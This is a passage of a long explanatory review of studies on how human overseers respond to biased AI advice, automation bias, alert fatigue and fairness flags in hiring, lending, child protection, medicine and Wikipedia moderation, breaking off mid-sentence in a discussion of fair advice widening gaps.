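For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The researchers told participants about the AI's bias, so failure to notice it can't explain the results.

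Before that, 528 members of the public had played the applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians.

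Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade. So the experiment tests whether people correct a bias they know about after something like a mild warning.

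The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Those without AI favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the discriminatory AI, the preference for women became a preference for men, and choices also moved against Italians. The professionals' own preferences among applicants, which they had stated beforehand, influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

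None of them followed the AI very closely, though. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. But overseers who reject nearly half of an AI's advice can still pass on a good part of its bias, and even a weak influence can do a lot of harm if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose people without AI would choose men and women equally often from 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, and an AI that favours men raises the men's share to 55 percent. Men would then be selected 550 times and women 450 times, so the women's selection rate would be 82 percent of the men's, barely enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

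Participants may have accepted the discriminatory grades partly because of how they were paid. The researchers paid professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned significantly more by following either AI completely. In the banking task, the discriminatory model was right about 92 percent of the time and the fair model about 85 percent. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers didn't test the models on a separate set of people.

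Interviews with thirteen participants who volunteered to talk through their choices support this. The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and of society, saw their role as representing their employer's point of view, and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that professionals often put company interests before fairness. We can't tell from thirteen volunteers how common this attitude is. But if it is common, a monitor that helps overseers notice discrimination won't be enough, because some will notice it and let it stand. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, which only their employers could give.

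### Recruiters and social workers on the job

Studies of people doing their real jobs are more encouraging. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, software has also offered them a list of 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy, which they can check or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each way of working, it divided the rate at which women in the database were selected by the rate for men, so a result of 1 means demographic parity.

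If recruiters had contacted only the people at the top of the AI's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the list reached 0.81, while those who checked it reached 0.85, the most balanced result of the three. The candidates this last group picked from the list had a ratio of 0.79, so they corrected some of its imbalance. The candidates they then found in their own searches had a ratio of 0.88.

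This doesn't establish that the recruiters noticed a bias. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from the search results, so recruiters couldn't simply count the women on a list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may aim for a varied selection, consciously or not. They also found that the ratio rose as recruiters looked more closely, from the candidates they saw, to those whose CVs they opened, to those they contacted.

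Combining recruiters with AI may help less than it appears to, because the recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The AI's own top picks had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters checked the list and, judging from the figure for all vacancies, roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. So recruiters seem to have used the list more for jobs where a balanced selection was slightly easier, which could explain some of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

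The other evidence from real work comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. A technical fault made some of the early scores wrong, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how the workers responded to those scores.

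The workers were good at catching scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been sound, since investigators who visited opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

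Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. The software marks the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline one. Workers investigated 66 percent of reports with this mark and 57 percent of those marked by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as a mistake if it differed from what the software should have calculated, so a family whose report was marked by mistake could still have needed a visit.

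The workers could listen to the call and look up the correct records, and they had learned the job before the software was introduced. But they may not have realised that the software was faulty. It displayed only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have detected the fault if they had also seen the data behind it. Like the participants who adjusted the Turkish applicants' scores, the workers could have overridden individual results that looked wrong without suspecting that the errors had a common cause.

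*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined racial disparities rather than faulty scores in the same county. Its *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) redid the calculations after officials sent corrected data. If the county had followed the scores alone in cases where workers had discretion, it would have investigated 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers who used the scores investigated 50.2 percent and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points.

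One worker's reasoning suggests how this could happen without anyone trying to correct for race. In an article by the research group GroupLens (2022), the worker discounts a parent's old criminal record because someone who was in prison ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The software counts criminal records, so if Black families are more likely to have an old record, a worker who ignores old records will narrow the racial gap even without intending to.

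Before the county introduced the software, workers investigated 50.5 percent of Black children and 42.7 percent of white children in such cases, a gap of 7.8 points that barely changed with the software. A less flattering reading of the data is that workers may have kept the software from widening the gap simply by relying on their own judgement about which families to investigate, including any bias in it. Cheng and colleagues had also found the software alone 4.5 points more accurate than the workers who used it, but in the corrected data the workers were 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

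In *Better Together?*, a newer study with a stronger design, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether teams of social workers in another US county could see a similar score. The trial covered 4,681 children. When teams could see the score, children later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this estimate was only marginally significant. The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores, and the researchers estimate that the teams were both more efficient and fairer than the algorithm would have been alone.

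In this trial the software also seems to have corrected a human bias, so an overseer who keeps overriding an AI may be the one who is discriminating. Without the score, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar risk. With the score, the rates were about the same. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

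### Why the results differ

The findings disagree partly because the researchers made different comparisons. In Allegheny County, they compared the workers with the software alone and found that people reduced its disparities. Wilson and colleagues compared people who had a biased AI with people who had none, and found that the AI made people discriminate. Both can happen at once, because an overseer whose decisions fall halfway between their own judgement and a biased AI's is less biased than the AI but more biased than they would be without it.

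A rough measure of how much the AI mattered is

weight = (together − people alone) ÷ (AI alone − people alone)

A weight of 1 means people with the AI ended up where the AI would have put them. A weight of 0 means the AI didn't change where they ended up, and a negative weight means they moved in the opposite direction.

| Study and measure | People alone | AI alone | Together | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
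| Wilson and colleagues, moderate bias: share favouring White candidates for high-status jobs | 49.3% | 73.7% | 75.0% | 1.05 |
| Wilson and colleagues, severe bias: the same | 49.3% | 100% | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach: German applicants' lead in points | −1.7 | 10 | 4.1 | 0.50 |
| Stapleton and colleagues: Black–white gap in investigations, in points | 7.8 | 17.9 | 7.1 | −0.07 |
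| Kaya and Bogers: women's rate divided by men's | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.854 | −0.36 |

The weights are rough estimates. In the German experiment, everyone had some kind of score, so "people alone" means people who had the unbiased tool. The Allegheny figures compare different years, and the Danish ones compare different vacancies. Even so, the weights range from no adoption of the AI's bias to complete adoption, and the choice of comparison can't explain a spread that wide.

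No study varied the features that distinguish these settings, so any explanation for the different results is an inference. The most plausible is that the overseers who resisted had information that the AI lacked or got wrong. Hotline workers heard the call and could open the family's records. Recruiters at Jobindex could run their own searches. Participants in the résumé experiment had only the résumés, which the researchers had matched so that none contradicted the AI. The German experiment falls in between. Its participants could see that two men had equivalent careers but unequal scores, and they removed part of the difference.

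Practice at doing the job without AI may also matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the risk score more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the software arrived. If that earlier practice explains the difference, the good results from Allegheny County could fade as people who have never worked without a score replace them. General professional experience doesn't seem to be enough, because the Joint Research Centre's participants were professionals too.

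Real consequences could make people more careful. A hotline worker who wrongly dismisses a report may leave a child in danger, while a participant in an online experiment risks losing at most a small payment. Time pressure explains less of the difference than one might expect, because child-protection teams also decide within minutes. There is also little sign that people resist severe bias better than moderate bias. In the résumé experiment, the weight people gave the AI's recommendations fell only from about 1 to 0.8 when the bias went from moderate to total.

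If independent information is what protects people, monitors can help most when overseers have little of it, such as when they screen short résumés from strangers. But those overseers are also the least able to check a flag. A hotline worker who doubts a flag can open the records, while a résumé screener may have to choose whether to believe the AI or the monitor.

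## When do people trust a flag, or its absence, too much?

A résumé screener who can't check a fairness monitor's flag has to decide how far to trust it, and how far to trust the monitor when it raises no flag. Researchers have studied both problems since the 1990s, but with automated advice about things like aircraft, X-rays and vandalism. None of the experiments below used fairness flags, so applying their results to fairness monitors is an inference.

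### The flight simulator

Much of this research goes back to *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), in which 80 students flew simulated flights with or without an automated aid. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marked point on a map. The aid announced these events and told students which button to press. It handled 88 of the 100 events correctly.

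Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent. Students with the aid also followed about 65 percent of its wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The value of such an aid depends on how often it is right. On the 88 events with correct instructions, students with the aid responded correctly 83 times and students without it 72 times, a gain of 11. On the 12 events where the aid failed, students with it responded correctly fewer than six times and students without it nearly every time, a loss of about six. Each failure therefore lost roughly four times as many correct responses as each correct instruction added. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would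 have stopped helping once it was right on fewer than about 80 percent of events. They would probably have trusted a worse aid less, so the true threshold is uncertain.

Students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. These are correlations among 39 people, so they don't show that changing someone's attitude would have changed their performance.

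In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or telling students that they must check the gauges. Only explaining both kinds of error and how to avoid them helped. Students with this training followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. But the explanation had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

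This difference makes sense if attention is the main problem, and the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention a central role in automation bias. People who get a wrong instruction at least know what to check, but they have to keep looking without a prompt to catch an event the aid misses.

### When the monitor raises no flag

Most of the decisions an overseer reviews would have no flag. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 135 of 1,000. A wrong flag will often lead her to open the file, where she may discover the mistake, but nothing leads her to open an unflagged file, so she may never learn what the monitor missed.

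The absence of a flag is still useful evidence. In that example, 5 percent of all decisions are unfair, but only about 1 percent of the unflagged ones are, so it is sensible for an overseer to spend less time on unflagged files. She trusts the monitor too much if the problems she misses because of it outweigh what she gains from its flags.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found signs that British mammogram readers trusted a program's marks, or their absence, too much. The program marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, and the readers decided which women to recall for further tests. The researchers deliberately chose 60 cases on which the program did badly. Thirty of the women had cancer. The program had marked the right place in ten of these cases, only wrong places in eleven,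 and nothing in nine. Twenty readers saw the X-rays with the program's output, and another 19 saw them without it.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with no mark | 94% | 88% |

With the program, readers recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers, but they also recalled fewer healthy women whose X-rays had no marks. This suggests that they required more evidence before recalling a woman whose X-ray was unmarked. The percentages for unmarked X-rays give a response threshold (c) of about 1.18 with the program and 0.64 without it. Sensitivity (d′) was also lower with the program, at about 0.75 compared with 1.07, so readers seem to have become somewhat worse at telling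 cancers from healthy cases.

The instructions told readers to study each X-ray in the normal way before looking at the program's marks, but this didn't protect them. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked X-rays less thoroughly, or noticed something odd and been reassured by the missing mark. The program usually put about two marks on each case, many of them false alarms, so readers who had learned to discount the marks could reasonably have found an unmarked X-ray more informative than a marked one.

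The experiment has several weaknesses. The researchers added the group without the program later, to check a surprising result, so they couldn't assign readers to groups at random. Half of the women had cancer, far more than in normal screening, and the readers knew the program from an earlier trial in which it had missed far fewer cancers. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on an X-ray, but when the researchers left these out, the rates for unmarked cancers were still 33 percent against 54 percent. However, in the earlier trial, with 50 readers and a more typical set of cases, the program had no significant effect on average accuracy.

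Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes* reports on an older study of more than 429,000 mammograms, in which false positives increased and biopsies rose by 20 percent after clinics introduced computer-aided reading software. In routine use, acting on wrong marks may therefore have done more harm than trusting the absence of a mark, although missed cancers are also harder to detect in clinical records.

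To apply the laboratory result to fairness, suppose Nora, the invented overseer who corrects 25 of 50 unfair decisions on her own, gets a monitor. She accepts all its correct flags, but her success on unflagged cases drops by the same proportion as the mammogram readers' did. If the monitor flags 40 of the 50 unfair decisions, she corrects those and about two others, far more than she did alone. If it flags only ten, she corrects those and about nine others, for a total of 19, which is fewer than she corrected alone. She breaks even if the monitor flags about 35 percent of unfair decisions. This exact number means little, since it mixes invented figures with medical ones. But a monitor whose flags are all correct could still do harm if it covers only a small part of the unfairness and overseers treat it as if it covered everything.

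### What makes people accept wrong advice

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people accept more wrong advice when correcting it takes effort. They asked 2,784 online participants to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's answers, so they knew which were wrong. All participants could accept a figure with one click. Half could reject one just as easily, while the other half had to find and enter the correct value.

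People who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, but accuracy was about the same in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants. The extra work therefore seems to have made people less willing to object without making them worse at the task, much as the unmarked X-rays mainly raised the readers' threshold.

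Participants in this experiment saved work by agreeing with the AI, but an overseer who agrees with a fairness monitor's flag usually creates work for herself, because she has to reopen the decision and perhaps justify a new one. Leaving the original score alone is easier, so she could be inclined to dismiss a flag even if it is right.

People's attitudes to AI were more consistently linked to their accuracy. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. This is again a correlation, and it would probably not hold for an AI that was almost always right, since scepticism would then mostly produce needless corrections.

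Two other things that might have made people more careful had no clear effect. When the AI got the first three figures wrong, participants were no better at checking the next seven than when it got the first three right. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either, perhaps because it was small or because people were already doing their best. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes the AI caused.

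A more recent study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at the West Point military academy with 702 civilians from nine countries. Participants looked at each aircraft for at most ten seconds and identified it as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The civilians had done the same task in 2022, and all were 25 or younger with some university education.

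On easy rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following wrong advice from the AI, and civilians 18.2 percent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, skill in the practice rounds, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45 percent of easy rounds. The experiment couldn't measure omission errors, because participants could change their answer only after receiving advice.

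Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage, although they acknowledge that they can't prove it. In their own model, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice, which casts some doubt on that explanation. The cadets also took part three years later than the civilians, all attended one selective institution, and had done much better in the practice rounds. Cadets did seem to show good judgement in one respect, because they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing. The civilians responded about equally to both descriptions. A monitor's users may likewise need to know how well it has performed to trust it the right amount.

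Knowing more about the task may not prevent overtrust. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, AI recommendations lowered the thresholds of better-informed participants as much as anyone else's. Benk and Miller call these participants experts, but they were members of the public, not professionals. People who received a recommendation together with a tool for exploring alternatives also had a lower threshold than people without help, but people who had only the tool did not, which suggests that the recommendation itself was responsible. In the groups that received a recommendation alone or with an explanation, the threshold also fell between the practice rounds and the test, so experience with the AI seems to have strengthened its influence.

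### What flags changed on Wikipedia

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) examined how volunteer Wikipedia moderators responded to flags during their usual work, whereas laboratory participants know they are being studied. The study covered 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. A machine-learning model scored each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging, and a tool placed coloured flags on edits above certain scores. Moderators could then leave an edit alone or reverse it.

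An edit just above a threshold is almost identical in quality to one just below it, but only the edit above gets the flag. The researchers could therefore compare edits on either side of each threshold and attribute a sudden jump in reversals to the flag. The chance of a reversal rose from about 6 to about 17 percent at the lowest threshold, "maybe damaging", and from about 25 to 47 percent at the next, "likely damaging".

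The flags concerned damage to articles, not fairness, but they affected how equally moderators treated people. Moderators can see whether an editor has an account and, if so, a profile, called a user page. Editors who lack either one attract more suspicion, sometimes undeservedly. The table shows the estimated share of edits that moderators reversed on each side of a threshold.

| Threshold | Kind of editor | Just below (no flag) | Just above (flag) |
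|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At the "likely damaging" threshold, the flag reduced the gap between unregistered and registered editors from 18 percentage points to about 6. Registered editors had been getting the benefit of the doubt, and they got much less of it when flagged. But at the "maybe damaging" threshold, the flag widened the gap between editors with and without user pages from about 2 points to 11. A flag can evidently narrow one gap between groups and widen another.

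The narrower gap may still have been unfair. The researchers found that the model overestimates the damage done by unregistered editors. If so, an unregistered editor's edit is less likely to be damaging than a registered editor's edit with the same score, and moderators should reverse it less often. But they reversed it more often, with or without the flag.

To see whether the extra reversals were mistakes, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor undid a reversal. For unregistered editors, a "likely damaging" flag reduced the share of reversals undone from about 3.1 to 2.8 percent. For registered editors without user pages, they detected no change. These results show no sign that the flags led moderators to make many bad decisions. But this is a weak test, because a third editor may have been persuaded by the same flag or may never have checked the reversal.

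The absence of a flag may have been the bigger problem. If the extra reversals at the "maybe damaging" threshold were justified, moderators should also have reversed about 11 more in every 100 of the nearly identical edits just below it. We can't tell whether they looked at these edits and trusted the missing flag or never looked at them, but any damage would stay in the article either way. An overseer with thousands of files may behave similarly. If so, whoever sets the monitor's threshold would largely decide which applicants get a second look.

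### Is this only a problem with crowd workers?

Many of the participants in these experiments were students or people earning small sums online, who may have accepted bad advice because the outcome didn't matter to them. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found some support for this objection. Nine of the studies they reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used crowd workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and others used experts on tasks outside their normal work. Three studies that gave experts tasks like those in their normal work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and the four that found none also gave experts such tasks.

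This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only nine studies, and the counts are a little unreliable. Ziadeh and Knoche divide the nine into groups of five, two and three, which add up to ten. Many of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present and gives people more reason to rely on an AI. So we can't tell from the review whether expertise, motivation or an easier task made the difference.

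Professionals whose normal work has high stakes can show the bias. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which an alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire to check, but virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The mammogram readers were practising professionals too. Neither group was risking a life in these experiments, but the pilots failed to follow a procedure that their answers show they knew.

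Motivation may matter more when it comes from the person than when others impose it. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that organisations could create the feeling.

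Error rates from crowd workers therefore probably overstate what would happen among experienced professionals, but professionals aren't immune. There is also less evidence about people using current AI in their jobs than the size of this literature suggests. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe research on automation bias in modern workplaces as still limited.

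### What should carry over to fairness flags

Automated signals change how much evidence people demand before they object, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to fairness monitors. It held for word puzzles, X-rays and Wikipedia edits, which have little in common. A fairness flag will probably make overseers more willing to overturn a decision, and its absence will probably make them less willing, whether or not the monitor is right.

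The harm from trusting a missing flag is harder to predict. Automation bias can only make people miss problems they would have noticed on their own. Skitka's students noticed 97 percent of the critical events without help, so automation bias could make them miss many. In the German hiring experiment, more than half of the participants missed a bias against Turkish applicants, so automation bias may do an overseer little harm, and a monitor may help her more. But she is also less likely to notice when the monitor misses something, because an unfair score looks like any other score, while anyone who looks at a gauge can see that it is in the red zone.

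The rates at which people followed wrong advice shouldn't carry over to fairness monitors at all. The students in Skitka's study had reliable gauges that contradicted the aid. An overseer rarely has such a reliable check, so accepting a wrong flag may be a reasonable judgement about a doubtful case.

Expertise may protect overseers less than it protects doctors. A radiologist can often find out later whether a patient had cancer, but a recruiter rarely gets such feedback. Years of hiring experience may therefore not produce any skill at judging a fairness flag.

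In the emissions experiment, how often participants caught the AI's errors depended on the kind of error. They caught 82 percent of the wrong figures when the AI had garbled a number and about 77 percent when it had copied a number from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31 percent when they had to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Much of this difference may reflect how hard each kind of error was to spot, not trust in the AI.

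A fairness flag involves both kinds of checking. Unica could confirm Alexa's score and her counterpart's within minutes, but deciding whether their universities justified the gap took research and judgement. A hurried overseer might confirm the scores and rely on the monitor for the rest.

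## When do people ignore flags, or follow only the ones they like?

People can lose faith in automated advice after a visible mistake, stop paying attention when there are too many alerts, or accept only the advice that suits them. The evidence for all three comes from other kinds of advice, such as forecasts and drug warnings, so applying it to fairness flags is an inference. A hurried overseer may also close a flag without reading it.

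### Losing faith after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as university admissions officers. Participants saw eight facts about each real MBA applicant, such as a test score and the parents' education, and predicted how the applicant had later done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw how they compared with the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

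The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a person. The same happened in a study where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues think people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, drivers who pick a slow route themselves think little of it, but they may stop using a GPS that picks one.

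An overseer rarely learns whether a flag was right, so she would lose faith over flags that look wrong to her, including some that are correct. She can also dismiss any flag without giving up the monitor. This may help, since Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

The 2015 finding concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that others cite it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. They argue that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement.

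Two recent meta-analyses suggest that people's willingness to follow AI depends heavily on the setting. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to call for attention to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, according to MIT Sloan. With a fairness monitor, the preference could go either way. Overseers may resist case flags more than group flags, because deciding whether Alexa's university justified her score means judging one person, while finding a gap in interview rates is a matter of counting.

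Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a milder average aversion, of 0.21 standard deviations, across 440 results on consumers. They say this aversion is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. It may therefore be weaker now than in 2015, because so many people use AI every day.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) divides the causes of aversion into beliefs and preferences, and the remedy depends on the cause. Seeing a monitor's record might persuade someone who believes the monitor is inaccurate, but probably not someone who simply dislikes taking advice from software.

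It is also easy to overestimate how often people reject good advice. In the aircraft experiment with cadets and civilians, participants seemed to reject correct AI advice in about 45 percent of easy rounds. Kahn and colleagues describe this test as covering advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the numbers don't fit that description. The 702 civilians played five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 45 percent of all rounds. That makes about 1,580 easy rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had no answer to change. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep their answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

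### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less and less attention to warnings because there are many of them and most are false or trivial. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where software warns doctors that a prescription may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. In a 2006 systematic review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of these alerts. In a 2014 study of outpatient care by Karen Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode about 53 percent of some 157,000 alerts.

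Override rates alone don't show that anyone is tired or careless, because a doctor should override a false alert. Nanji and colleagues judged about half of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, 95 of the monitor's 135 flags were wrong, so an overseer with perfect judgement would override about 70 percent of the flags.

People may tire of alerts because sorting useful ones from useless ones takes effort, or because they grow numb to an alert over time. Jessica Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations in 2017 with data on 112 primary-care clinicians. The clinicians were about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in a visit, and they accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But their response to a newly introduced alert didn't decline over time. If this carries over to fairness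 monitors, the number of flags and how often they repeat matter more than how long the monitor has been in use. A group monitor that checks its rule after every decision could be especially tiring, since it may repeat the same warning until somebody fixes the scoring program.

When false alarms make people respond less to an aid, laboratory researchers call it the "cry wolf" effect. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 20 studies of diagnostic aids and estimated that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one if it was less than about 70 percent reliable.

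An organisation could easily misapply this figure, because reliability can mean either the share of all decisions a monitor classifies correctly or the share of its flags that are right. The monitor in the example classifies 895 of the 1,000 decisions correctly, so it is about 90 percent reliable by the first measure and seems safely above the threshold. But only about 30 percent of its flags are right, and an overseer who reads only flagged files will judge it by those. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues gave people alarms of varying reliability while they were busy with another task. Most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were true. An overseer who did this with the example monitor would act on about 40 of its 135 flags.

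### Following advice that fits

Some overseers read the flags but accept mainly those that agree with what they already believe, which is called selective adherence. Two public administration researchers tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence they had. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

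In the first experiment, 605 citizens followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no evidence of automation bias. The second, with 904 citizens, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and people were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between the algorithm's predictions and the expert's.

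The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, didn't find this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group from before the scandal, and civil servants may differ from other citizens anyway. So only one of the two experiments that tested selective adherence to a stereotype found it.

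In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers who discount advice that contradicts them may catch some of the system's mistakes, but if they are biased, even a fair system can do little to correct them.

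Giving extra weight to advice that matches one's own view isn't always a bias. Suppose an overseer judges 80 percent of cases correctly, the monitor judges 70 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, she is right 63 percent of the time, so she has good reason to keep her own view unless the file gives her a reason to change it. But an overseer whose judgement rests on a stereotype feels just as sure of herself as an accurate one.

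Evidence from American courts suggests that judges ignore algorithmic advice or follow it selectively. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of earlier research, concludes that judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice and typically make things worse when they do. In Kentucky, judges overrode a risk tool's recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants, and racial gaps in initial bail decisions grew. In Allegheny County, by contrast, hotline workers who departed from risk scores narrowed the racial gap that the scores alone would have produced.

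### How fair advice can widen a gap

Selective adherence can do harm even when the advice is sound. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. Its loan officers, working alone, approve 50 from group A and 40 from group B. An AI then advises approving 55 from each group, which satisfies demographic parity. How the approval gap changes depends on which advice the officers accept.

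| Officers accept the advice for | A approved | B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Both groups | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Group A only | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| Group B only | 50 | 55 | 5, in B's favour |

If the officers follow the AI's advice only when it is favorable to group A, the gap grows from 10 points to 15, even though all the advice they accept is fair and every change they make is an approval.

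Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out which advice can't backfire in this way, whatever the officers accept. With A as the group that does better when people decide alone, the advice must meet three conditions:

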